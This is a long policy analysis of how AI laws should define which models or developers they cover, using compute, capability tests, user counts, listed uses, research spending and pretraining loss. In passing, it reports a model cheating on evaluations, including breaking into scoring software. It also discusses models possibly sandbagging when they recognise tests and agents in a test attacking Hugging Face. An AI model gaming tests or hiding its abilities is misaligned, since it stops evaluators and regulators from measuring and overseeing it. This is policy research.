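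Cheating can distort a score more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A law would have to specify in advance how to count cheating, and the right rule depends on the harm. A model that breaks into the scoring software during a hacking test fails its assigned task but demonstrates the skill the law is concerned with, while doing the same in a biology test would give no evidence of its ability in biology.

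### From test scores to real attacks

Even a fair score on a well-defined task can overstate what a model does in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

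METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, partly to study this gap. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A test that relied on models lacking judgment might therefore not stay valid for long.

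The gap matters less for hacking than for most work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found AI agents strongest where progress is easy to check, which includes finding software vulnerabilities. Agents completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an opponent would do, and a serious attack usually needs all of these. A test that covered only vulnerability hunting would therefore overstate what a novice can do with the model, though perhaps not what an experienced criminal can do, since the criminal supplies the judgment. Which error drafters should worry about depends on the harm they choose to address.

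### Tests that nearly every model passes

A test is saturated when the best models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR has warned since May 2026 that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The problem was visible in March, when Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The problem looks worse in biology, where the research group Epoch AI found the publicly described tests of biological risk "essentially entirely saturated", according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

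Saturation matters less for a legal trigger than for a ranking, because the regulator only needs to know whether a model is above a cut-off, not how far above. An easy test also remains useful for clearing weak models, since a model that cannot do the easy version of a task is very unlikely to manage the hard one. But testers can no longer use a saturated test to show that a strong model is safe. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the company's "High" level of cyber capability.

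A law would therefore have to say what happens when a test result is inconclusive. If the duties apply unless the developer can rule out the danger, the law will cover some harmless models that saturate the tests. If the regulator has to prove the danger, dangerous models will avoid the duties whenever the tests are poor, and developers will benefit from keeping the tests poor. Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right for harms on the scale of mass casualties, provided the first duties are modest.

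Clearing a model because it failed an easy test only works if the model performed as well as it could, and a model that recognizes a test could underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, another testing group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated that it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this may not be reassuring. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often and not write it down. Testers can look for hidden ability by briefly training the model on the tasks to see whether its score jumps, but they need much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

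### Who runs the test

Developers know their own models best and can test them earliest. Toner and Fist warned that developers who tested their own models would be "grading their own homework" and wanted governments to build expertise, especially on cyber and nuclear risks.

Outside testers have since gained a good deal of access, but on terms the companies set. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions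 and say where they depended on redacted material.

These terms would not work for a legal trigger, although protecting trade secrets is a reasonable aim. A company could withhold the evidence for a finding that cost it money, and a rival could never check a finding in the company's favor. A statute would need to give testers the right to test the unprotected model and let them send the full results to the regulator, even if the public got a shorter version.

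Testing capacity is also a problem. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs, and the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. In the spring of 2026 it had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it can't promise to cover every important model, which is fine for a research group but not for a body that decides whom a law covers.

### The need for a cheap filter

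The best argument for keeping a compute threshold as a first step is that testing every new model directly would take too much work. At two weeks per model, a single team would need almost forty years to test a thousand models. Transformer made this argument soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that such testing would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk.

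But nobody tests a dangerous model that slips under the filter. Transformer argued in 2024 that new dangers would appear first in the models with the most compute, but that argument is much weaker since Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs. Transformer did foresee the problem, and one of its suggestions, taken from versions of SB 1047, was to also cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. However, finding out whether a model is similar requires testing it, which the filter was meant to avoid.

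Anthropic's October draft keeps a compute filter but sets it lower. It classes models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Such broad coverage matters much less if the only immediate duty is testing.

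A short automated test could also serve as the filter. Developers could run a fixed set of simple hacking tasks on a model in a few hours, and most models would fail and need no further attention. Saturation would hardly matter, since the test only has to clear weak models. This approach resembles an option Toner and Fist describe, in which a law covers many companies but lets them exempt themselves by showing that they qualify. A developer could train its model to fail the test, but anyone with access to the released model could rerun the test. A developer who deliberately builds a hacking tool would not take part, which would be a problem with any choice of metric.

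### A lower compute threshold for biology

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which was halfway between a general compute threshold and a capability test. It used the subject of the data as a proxy for the type of danger and the amount of compute as a proxy for how advanced the model was. A developer knows both before training starts, so this kind of threshold avoids the long wait for test results.

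A hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^23 operations in under twelve days. A university laboratory could do that, so this threshold was tolerable mainly because it triggered only a duty to report.

The biological threshold was also crude because it treated all biological sequences alike. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released a genome model called Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, using roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the threshold. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants to make misuse harder, but this would not have affected whether the order covered the model. A threshold for models trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses would fit the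 purpose better, still apply before training, and give developers a reason to leave those genomes out.

The same design would not work for cyberattacks. Few general models are trained on large collections of viral genomes, but nearly all are trained on computer code, so regulators couldn't use training data to tell a likely hacking tool from an ordinary assistant.

### A federal definition based on capabilities

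In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress give the job of defining frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tested DeepSeek's models. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address, and update it regularly as the technology advances.

An agency could replace a saturated test without waiting for the legislature to vote. It could also keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models on the questions, and it could draw on classified knowledge of how real attacks work. States would have one definition to copy instead of several that diverge over time.

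But secrecy would make it harder for developers to predict whether the law will cover them. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing the harm being tested for, sample tasks, the passing score and the permitted tools some months before each change takes effect. Consultation carries a different risk, because the companies that know most about testing are the ones the definition would cover.

CAISI would also have to choose between the two meanings of "frontier" that Toner and Fist distinguish, the most advanced models and the risky ones. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to stay small and complains that a threshold of 10^26 operations is projected to cover more than 200 notable models by 2030. That projection, from Epoch AI, predates Anthropic's disclosure and may now be too high. But if 200 models could help a novice break into a hospital's network, a definition based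 on that capability ought to cover all 200. Keeping the number small would mean raising the triggering score every year, which would release models from the law even though they had not become any safer.

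## Which metric captures harm that comes from wide use?

Bommasani and colleagues recommend thresholds based on impact for harm that comes from wide use, such as the harm a chatbot could do when millions of lonely people come to rely on it. A test of hacking ability would miss this harm because it measures what one person could do with a model, and the chatbot may do nothing technically impressive. Legislators have mostly measured impact by counting users. The EU, China and, until September 2026, California have all applied user counts to AI services.

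### Harms that add up and harms that need one person

One kind of "societal-scale harm" grows as more people adopt a product. If a companion chatbot leaves one user in a thousand seriously dependent on it, about 10 people will be dependent when it has 10,000 users, and about 45,000 when it has 45 million. Harm from manipulation and biased decisions grows in much the same way, although the people harmed by biased decisions are often not users. For example, a hiring tool used by 200 employers might reject a million applicants.

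An engineered pandemic would also harm a whole society, but a single user could start it. Suppose one user in a million has both the intention and the skill to misuse a dangerous model. The chance that a model with *N* users has at least one such person among them is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^*N*

If one user in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack, the chance that a service has at least one such user is about 10% at 100,000 users, 63% at a million and nearly 100% at 45 million. More users make a catastrophe more likely, but the risk is already very high long before a service reaches tens of millions. The calculation also treats attackers as a random sample of the public. A real attacker would look for the most useful model, which might have only a few hundred users.

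A threshold based on the number of users can suit a law about dependence or manipulation, but in a law about weapons, any such threshold would leave out models that are dangerous before they reach it.

### The EU's 45 million users

The Digital Services Act's heaviest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. Article 33, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires the European Commission to reset the number to 10% of the population when the population has changed enough, and Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* gives the required change as at least 5%. A share of the population is a sensible cut-off for harm to a society. It also remains useful over time, because populations change slowly and better algorithms can't make the number obsolete.

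On August 31, 2026, the Commission applied this threshold to an AI chatbot for the first time. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159 million ChatGPT users in the EU for the six months to March, three and a half times the cut-off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Nearly all of these risks grow with the number of users, so the metric fits the duties well.

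The user count fits the Act's purpose less well because of which users it includes. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, because the top tier of the Act covers only platforms and search engines. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", which ChatGPT could do once it had web access. The 159 million are users of the search function, "only a slice" of the total, according to the paper. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about a divorce but never triggers a web search may be missing from the count, even though that person is closer to the Act's concern about mental well-being than someone looking up train times.

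A companion app with 60 million European users and no search function might fall outside the top tier, unless it counted as a platform for some other reason. The extent of OpenAI's duties beyond search is also unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of these questions to stay open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

### California drops its one-million threshold

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, requires companies to mark AI-generated images, video and audio with a hidden label and to offer a free tool that detects the label. As enacted, it applied to producers of generative AI systems that people in the state could use and had more than a million monthly "visitors or users" (quoted in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California AI Transparency Act (2024)*, 2024).

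The final definition set no period for counting the million users, so it was unclear whether one month of unusually high use was enough. An earlier draft, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, had averaged the figure over the preceding 12 months. The final definition also did not specify that the users had to be in California. It included systems that produce only text, but the duties applied only to images, video and audio, according to the technology news site TechInformed, so a text chatbot could pass the threshold and have nothing to label.

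The law took effect on August 2, 2026. On September 30, Governor Newsom signed SB 1000, which removed the threshold with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law now covers any person who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) explains that legislators wanted the labeling duties to reach people who download and modify open-source systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes harms they had in mind: fake nude images of 16 eighth-graders that circulated at one California middle school, and a Hong Kong company's loss of $25.6 million after fraudsters faked a video call with its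 managers. In both cases a few people with the right software could do all the damage, which supports covering people who modify open-source systems. Labels are also less useful when small tools don't have to add them, because viewers may take an unlabeled fake for a real picture.

SB 1000's sponsor, Senator Becker, also argued that labeling costs little compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that trains its own model, but much less so for a graduate student who downloads a free image generator, changes it and puts it on a public web page. The student now has broadly the same labeling duties as OpenAI, although the final law makes them easier to meet by letting providers rely on somebody else's verification tool. Compliance is a separate problem, because a person who adapts an open model to make fake nudes can probably also remove the labeling code.

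Legislators kept a user threshold in another part of the act. It defines a large online platform as one that exceeded two million unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months, and only these platforms must show people where content came from (CalMatters, 2026). The number of people a fake deceives depends on the audience of the site that spreads it, so a user threshold suits distributors far better than it suits makers of the tools used to create fakes.

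### China's rule for AI companions

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, target dependence more directly than any of these. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that led to the rules. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and style of conversation to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. They don't cover ordinary customer-service bots, question-answering services and work assistants, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026).

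Within that group, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial internet regulator when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Article 22, as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), also requires the assessment and report when a provider launches a service or adds human-like features, when new technology changes the service substantially, and when the service may threaten national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* confirms that the first assessment comes before launch.

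China's cut-off of 100,000 people is about 0.007% of its population of 1.4 billion, far below the EU's 10%. The gap is easier to understand because China's rule covers only services built around emotional attachment, where the share of users at risk is presumably much higher than on a search engine. China's rule also imposes a lighter duty than the EU's, which requires risk assessments, independent audits and access to data.

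Counting both registered and active users is useful. Registered users are easy to count, but the total includes people who tried the app once and never returned. The number of active users is more closely related to the harm, but neither figure measures how heavily people use the service. An app with 90,000 active users who each spend three hours a day on it is used for 270,000 hours daily, while one with a million active users who each spend five minutes is used for about 83,000. Only the second passes the active-user cut-off, although dependence is more likely among users of the first. Time per user would be a better metric for this purpose, and the company running the app almost certainly records it.

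This gap does limited damage because the smaller app needed an assessment at launch and some duties apply at any size. Article 19, for example, requires providers to give users an easy way to leave and forbids them from prolonging a conversation to stop a user from logging out.

### Where counting goes wrong

Counting users works best when one company runs a service on its own computers and each person has one account, but many AI products don't work like that.

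A developer that publishes its model's weights can see roughly how often people download them, but very little about how they use them. A single copy might sit unused or power an app with five million users. California's law deals with this partly by regulating the sites that offer models for download. Its definition of these hosting platforms contains no user count, and their duties begin in January 2027.

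Models built into other companies' products cause a similar problem. If ten apps with 30 million European users each run on one model, none reaches 45 million, but a flaw in the model could affect up to 300 million people. A law could add up the users of every product built on a model, but the developer would need figures from its customers, who may have customers of their own. In a related objection to SB 1000, the technology industry group TechNet asked for an exemption for sales to businesses, arguing that a developer neither knows nor controls what its customers' users generate.

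User counts can be too high or too low because accounts don't always correspond to individual people. An AI agent can open accounts and run searches for its owner, and one owner may have dozens of agents. The preamble to the Digital Services Act allows companies to exclude bots and scrapers if they can do so without extra tracking, but doesn't require it. The Act also treats businesses as users, according to the preamble text from the law firm Hannes Snellman, so a firm whose 5,000 employees share one login might add only one to the total. To get exact numbers, a regulator would have to make companies identify their users, which would harm privacy.

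Fast growth is harder to deal with than any of this, because users can be counted only after they have started using the product. In 2025 OpenAI's video app Sora reached a million downloads in five days while it was still invitation-only, according to an article the Senate committee quotes. The Digital Services Act is slow by comparison, because it uses a six-month average and then gives a company four months to comply. If a service's users doubled every two months, it would have about 90 million monthly users by the time its six-month average reached 45 million. If that growth continued through the four months for compliance, it would have 360 million users, roughly four-fifths of the EU's population, before the duties took effect.

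ChatGPT has grown more slowly than that, but the delay is still long. Its average user count was far above the cut-off by the end of March 2026, and the compliance deadline is at least nine months later. The delay matters most for harms that are difficult to undo, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. The obvious remedy is to require an assessment at launch, as China does, and use the user count only for more expensive duties such as audits.

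### Business users as a measure of dependence

A society can also depend on a model through the companies that build on it. If the developer withdraws the model or makes it worse with an update, the failure spreads to banks, clinics and shops whose customers may never have heard of the developer. Counting individual users would miss most of these customers. If 10,000 businesses each use the model to serve 5,000 people, it affects up to 50 million people, more than the Digital Services Act's cut-off, even if none of them uses it directly.

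The EU's AI Act measures wide use by the number of registered users. Under an annex on general-purpose models, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This is one of several criteria the Commission considers when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

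The figure of 10,000 probably comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law that uses 10,000 business users as part of its test for dominant platforms. That law counts businesses active during the year, however, while the AI Act counts registered ones. A developer could reach the AI Act's figure with 10,000 sole traders who signed up for a free trial, but fall far below it with 300 customers that include most of Europe's hospitals.

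A business is dependent on a model when it can't easily switch to another. A bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around one model is far more dependent than a shop that could replace its chatbot supplier in an afternoon. Counting the customers in essential services that have no working substitute would therefore be a better metric than counting all business users, but it would require a survey. The number of business users is still a reasonable way to find models whose customers are worth surveying, and developers can produce it from their billing records.

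### Duties that follow the use

For biased decisions, legislators can base duties on what the software does instead of how many users it has. Newsom leaned toward this approach when he vetoed SB 1047, partly because the bill took too little account of high-risk uses, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Colorado has gone furthest in this direction. Its 2024 law on AI in important decisions never took effect, partly because of the expected cost. Technology companies warned that the law would lead firms to avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The 2025 proposal to amend it would have exempted firms based on headcount, revenue and number of decisions. The statute that replaced it in May 2026 has no size threshold.

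The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. The bill doesn't cover using a tool to summarize files for a human reviewer if the tool produces no score or recommendation that sways the result.

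A business that uses such software must tell people beforehand. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". Developers must give their business customers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. The duties cover decisions made from January 1, 2027, though *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, May 2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay them.

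Leaving out a size threshold makes sense for this harm. Suppose 2,000 small landlords each use the same biased program to screen 50 applicants. Any plausible size test would exempt all of them, yet together they would screen 100,000 applicants. An applicant whom the program scores unfairly loses the apartment however many units the landlord owns.

Such a law is hard to draft because it has to define its scope in words instead of with a number. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the Colorado statute if nobody markets, configures or intends them for these decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. A developer can meet its part of that condition by adding a sentence to its terms. An employer that sets up the same chatbot to rank job applicants probably loses the exemption, since the condition refers to the intentions of any "person", but a court may have to settle that.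 Business groups objected on similar grounds to California's SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, criticizing SB 947's "overly broad definitions or undefined standards".

Lawmakers also add exceptions to the list of uses. Colorado's list includes health care, but the statute exempts most organizations covered by federal health-privacy law from its main duties, except in employment decisions. These organizations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. They must disclose more, including how to request a human review, when they use such technologies to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance.

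### Counting users or listing uses

The best reason to count users, despite errors in the count, is that a user threshold can cover harms nobody has foreseen. It applies to a service because of its reach and then requires the company to look for harms. A list of uses covers only the harms legislators thought to include. Colorado's definition of an important decision, for example, leaves out advertising, product recommendations, search and content moderation, which are the most likely channels for manipulation. Emotional dependence doesn't involve a decision about anybody, so a companion app could have half the state as users and still have no duties under the statute.

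User thresholds are also easier to enforce. The European Commission can send specialists to a few dozen very large services, but Colorado's attorney general is solely responsible for enforcing the new duties against every employer, lender and landlord in the state that uses such software. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

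With that budget, nearly all compliance will have to come from companies that read and obey the law, or from applicants who complain. Colorado could keep its duties universal and still use a count to choose whom to inspect. The natural count would be the total number of people each program had scored across all the businesses that use it. A tool shared by 2,000 small landlords would then rank near the top.

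## Which metric reaches risks that arise inside a developer before release?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. The harm did not depend on any customer, so counting users would not have helped anyone foresee it.

Developers can keep strong models to themselves for months. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published data on three models it had not released, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best model it was selling, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A spy who copied the weights of such a model would get its abilities without paying for training. An unreleased model could also act wrongly inside the company, or help researchers build its successor much faster.

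Some internal risks do not come from any particular model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), gives the hypothetical examples of a foreign government stealing a valuable training method and a disloyal employee sabotaging a company's safety systems. The paper also describes a risk that testing models one at a time could miss. A developer might have a very capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two working together could pose serious risks.

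Revenue is a poor guide to risks that arise before release, since a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Test results come late because dangerous behavior may develop during training, when it is hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous property triggered the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

Developers know training compute in advance, but automated research makes it harder to use as a threshold. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a far more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the successor, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work.

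### A trigger on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these questions with an entity-based trigger. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they mention a variant that counts spending on compute alone. Once a company qualifies, the law can regulate its whole research operation, including how it vets staff and guards its secrets.

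American law already regulates banks largely as whole companies, while it regulates drugs one product at a time. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal controls fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers.

This trigger suits internal risks partly because a company budgets for research before the resulting model exists, so duties can begin before training. The list of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were at the frontier, few enough for a government with little technical expertise to watch closely.

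A company trigger also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. If the duties fall on the company, the law can require a report at regular intervals, plus another before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

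A threshold based on research spending also covers companies without sales. Safe Superintelligence would meet the sample definition if it spent just over a third of its $3 billion on research in a single year.

### Accounting, corporate structure and efficient developers

A company could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Banking rules, for example, treat companies under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden split would also be easy to notice.

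Deciding which spending counts is harder. A company that builds both chatbots and advertising software would have to divide its engineers' pay between them. Counting only compute would avoid that problem, but a company that owns its data centers has no invoice for each chip-hour and would have to assign a cost to it. Accounting methods for this exist, but they leave a company near the threshold some room to choose the figure it reports.

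The most serious objection is that the law would miss developers that spend little. A small team might build a dangerous model for $50 million by starting from a free one. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a trigger on large companies won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

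How much this matters depends on which internal risk the law is meant to address. Speeding up frontier research takes many experiments, so a company that spends little is less likely to do it. Spending is a weaker guide to the risk of theft, because a thief cares how good the model is, not what it cost to make.

A law could also use a model trigger to impose duties on the whole company, covering any developer that has ever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it brings back the difficulties of counting compute.

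### SB 27 and the purpose of slowing development

A more recent purpose is to slow AI development itself. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. The paper argues for delaying such development to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes.

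Even some people who expect governments to try the idea are skeptical of it. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that it is much easier to endorse than any of the flawed mechanisms for achieving it.

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, attempts to reach these risks by regulating any "very large frontier developer". The term covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Spending means compute plus staff pay. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. Becker said of AI development, "It's just moving too fast" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Focal News' *California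 Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five laboratories.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, set out the main provisions:

| Provision | Timing | Effect on a covered developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | From April 1, 2027 | It may use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research |
| Deployment lag | From April 1, 2027 | It must wait a set time before using a new or changed model for AI research |
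| Visibility reports | Monthly | It must publish its models' capabilities, staff surveys and its division of compute |
| State powers | From July 2027 | The Office of Emergency Services may slow progress in other ways or set a minimum for safety work |
| Independent verification | From October 1, 2028 | An outside body must check the reports |

The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the lag blank. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million per violation per day or a share of worldwide revenue, and the bill leaves that share blank too.

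During the deployment lag, a developer may sell the model to customers but may not use it to automate its own research. The concern is that the company's researchers will have AI build better AI faster than people can check it. A law meant to prevent misuse, such as one about bioweapons, would instead keep the model from the public first.

### Does research spending fit that purpose?

Research spending fits its purpose better than the other metrics fit theirs, because it is nearly the same thing as the activity the law is meant to slow. It also leaves out companies that only use AI. The $1 billion threshold is ten times the one in AB 1, which makes sense because the duties are much heavier. But a rival that spends $900 million would face no cap and could catch up while the law slowed the leaders.

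The 10^25 condition is the weaker part of the test. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but their main concern is that the cap and the lag apply only to models above that figure. They think a newly trained model below 10^25 can probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would leave available. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its 2026 models took far fewer than 10^26 operations makes this more plausible. The $1 billion also includes only research on models above 10^25, so a developer might escape the definition by keeping its models below that level.

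By a rough calculation, a company spending $1 billion could train a hundred models that all stay below the compute threshold. If it spends half on staff and half on chips at $2 an hour, it gets 250 million chip-hours. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is 9 × 10^26 operations, enough for a hundred training runs of 9 × 10^24 each. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, and the spending test could largely serve its purpose without it.

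They also point out that a developer could send research elsewhere. A start-up may use a large developer's newest model for AI research without delay, and the start-up's discoveries could then reach the developer. The bill also lets each company choose how to count operations on different kinds of chip, so companies with a wider mix of chips have more ways to lower the share they report. The bill doesn't require an outside check of that share for the first 18 months.

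A percentage cap has a further weakness because it limits the share of a company's compute that goes to research, not the amount. A company that cut research from 64% of its chips to 20% could restore the original number of research chips by expanding its total supply to 3.2 times its original size. If its supply doubled every year, that would take about 20 months. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon also has doubts about caps of this kind, but Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he considers the situation urgent.

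Mowshowitz argues that rules for the largest laboratories would put them at a disadvantage, though he expects critics to say the rules protect them from competition. He is probably right about SB 27, because a cap on research restricts only the companies above the threshold, whereas a duty to write documents can favor a company that already has lawyers.

Descriptions of the bill's aim also differ, which affects the choice of metric. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a bill to slow down AI advances, while Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* describes a bill to ensure that safety keeps pace with innovation. Caps on research spending and compute suit the first aim. For the second, the state would also need to measure safety, for instance by how reliably a company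 can detect misbehavior by its own models, and loosen the caps as safety improves.

### Pretraining loss as a common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit tied to the model instead of the budget. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on November 22 that developers should share a measure of how well their models predict text after pretraining. If *p*ᵢ is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *n* tokens is

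loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone. Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss, which a developer can measure long before release. Unlike compute, loss also reflects improvements in algorithms.

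OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its private code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

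The same figures show that loss can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining.

Kaplan made this the first of three objections in his reply for Anthropic on December 4. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his numbers. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Outsiders can't easily check the scores because the index is Anthropic's own, but hardly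 anyone would dispute that o1 was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and code.

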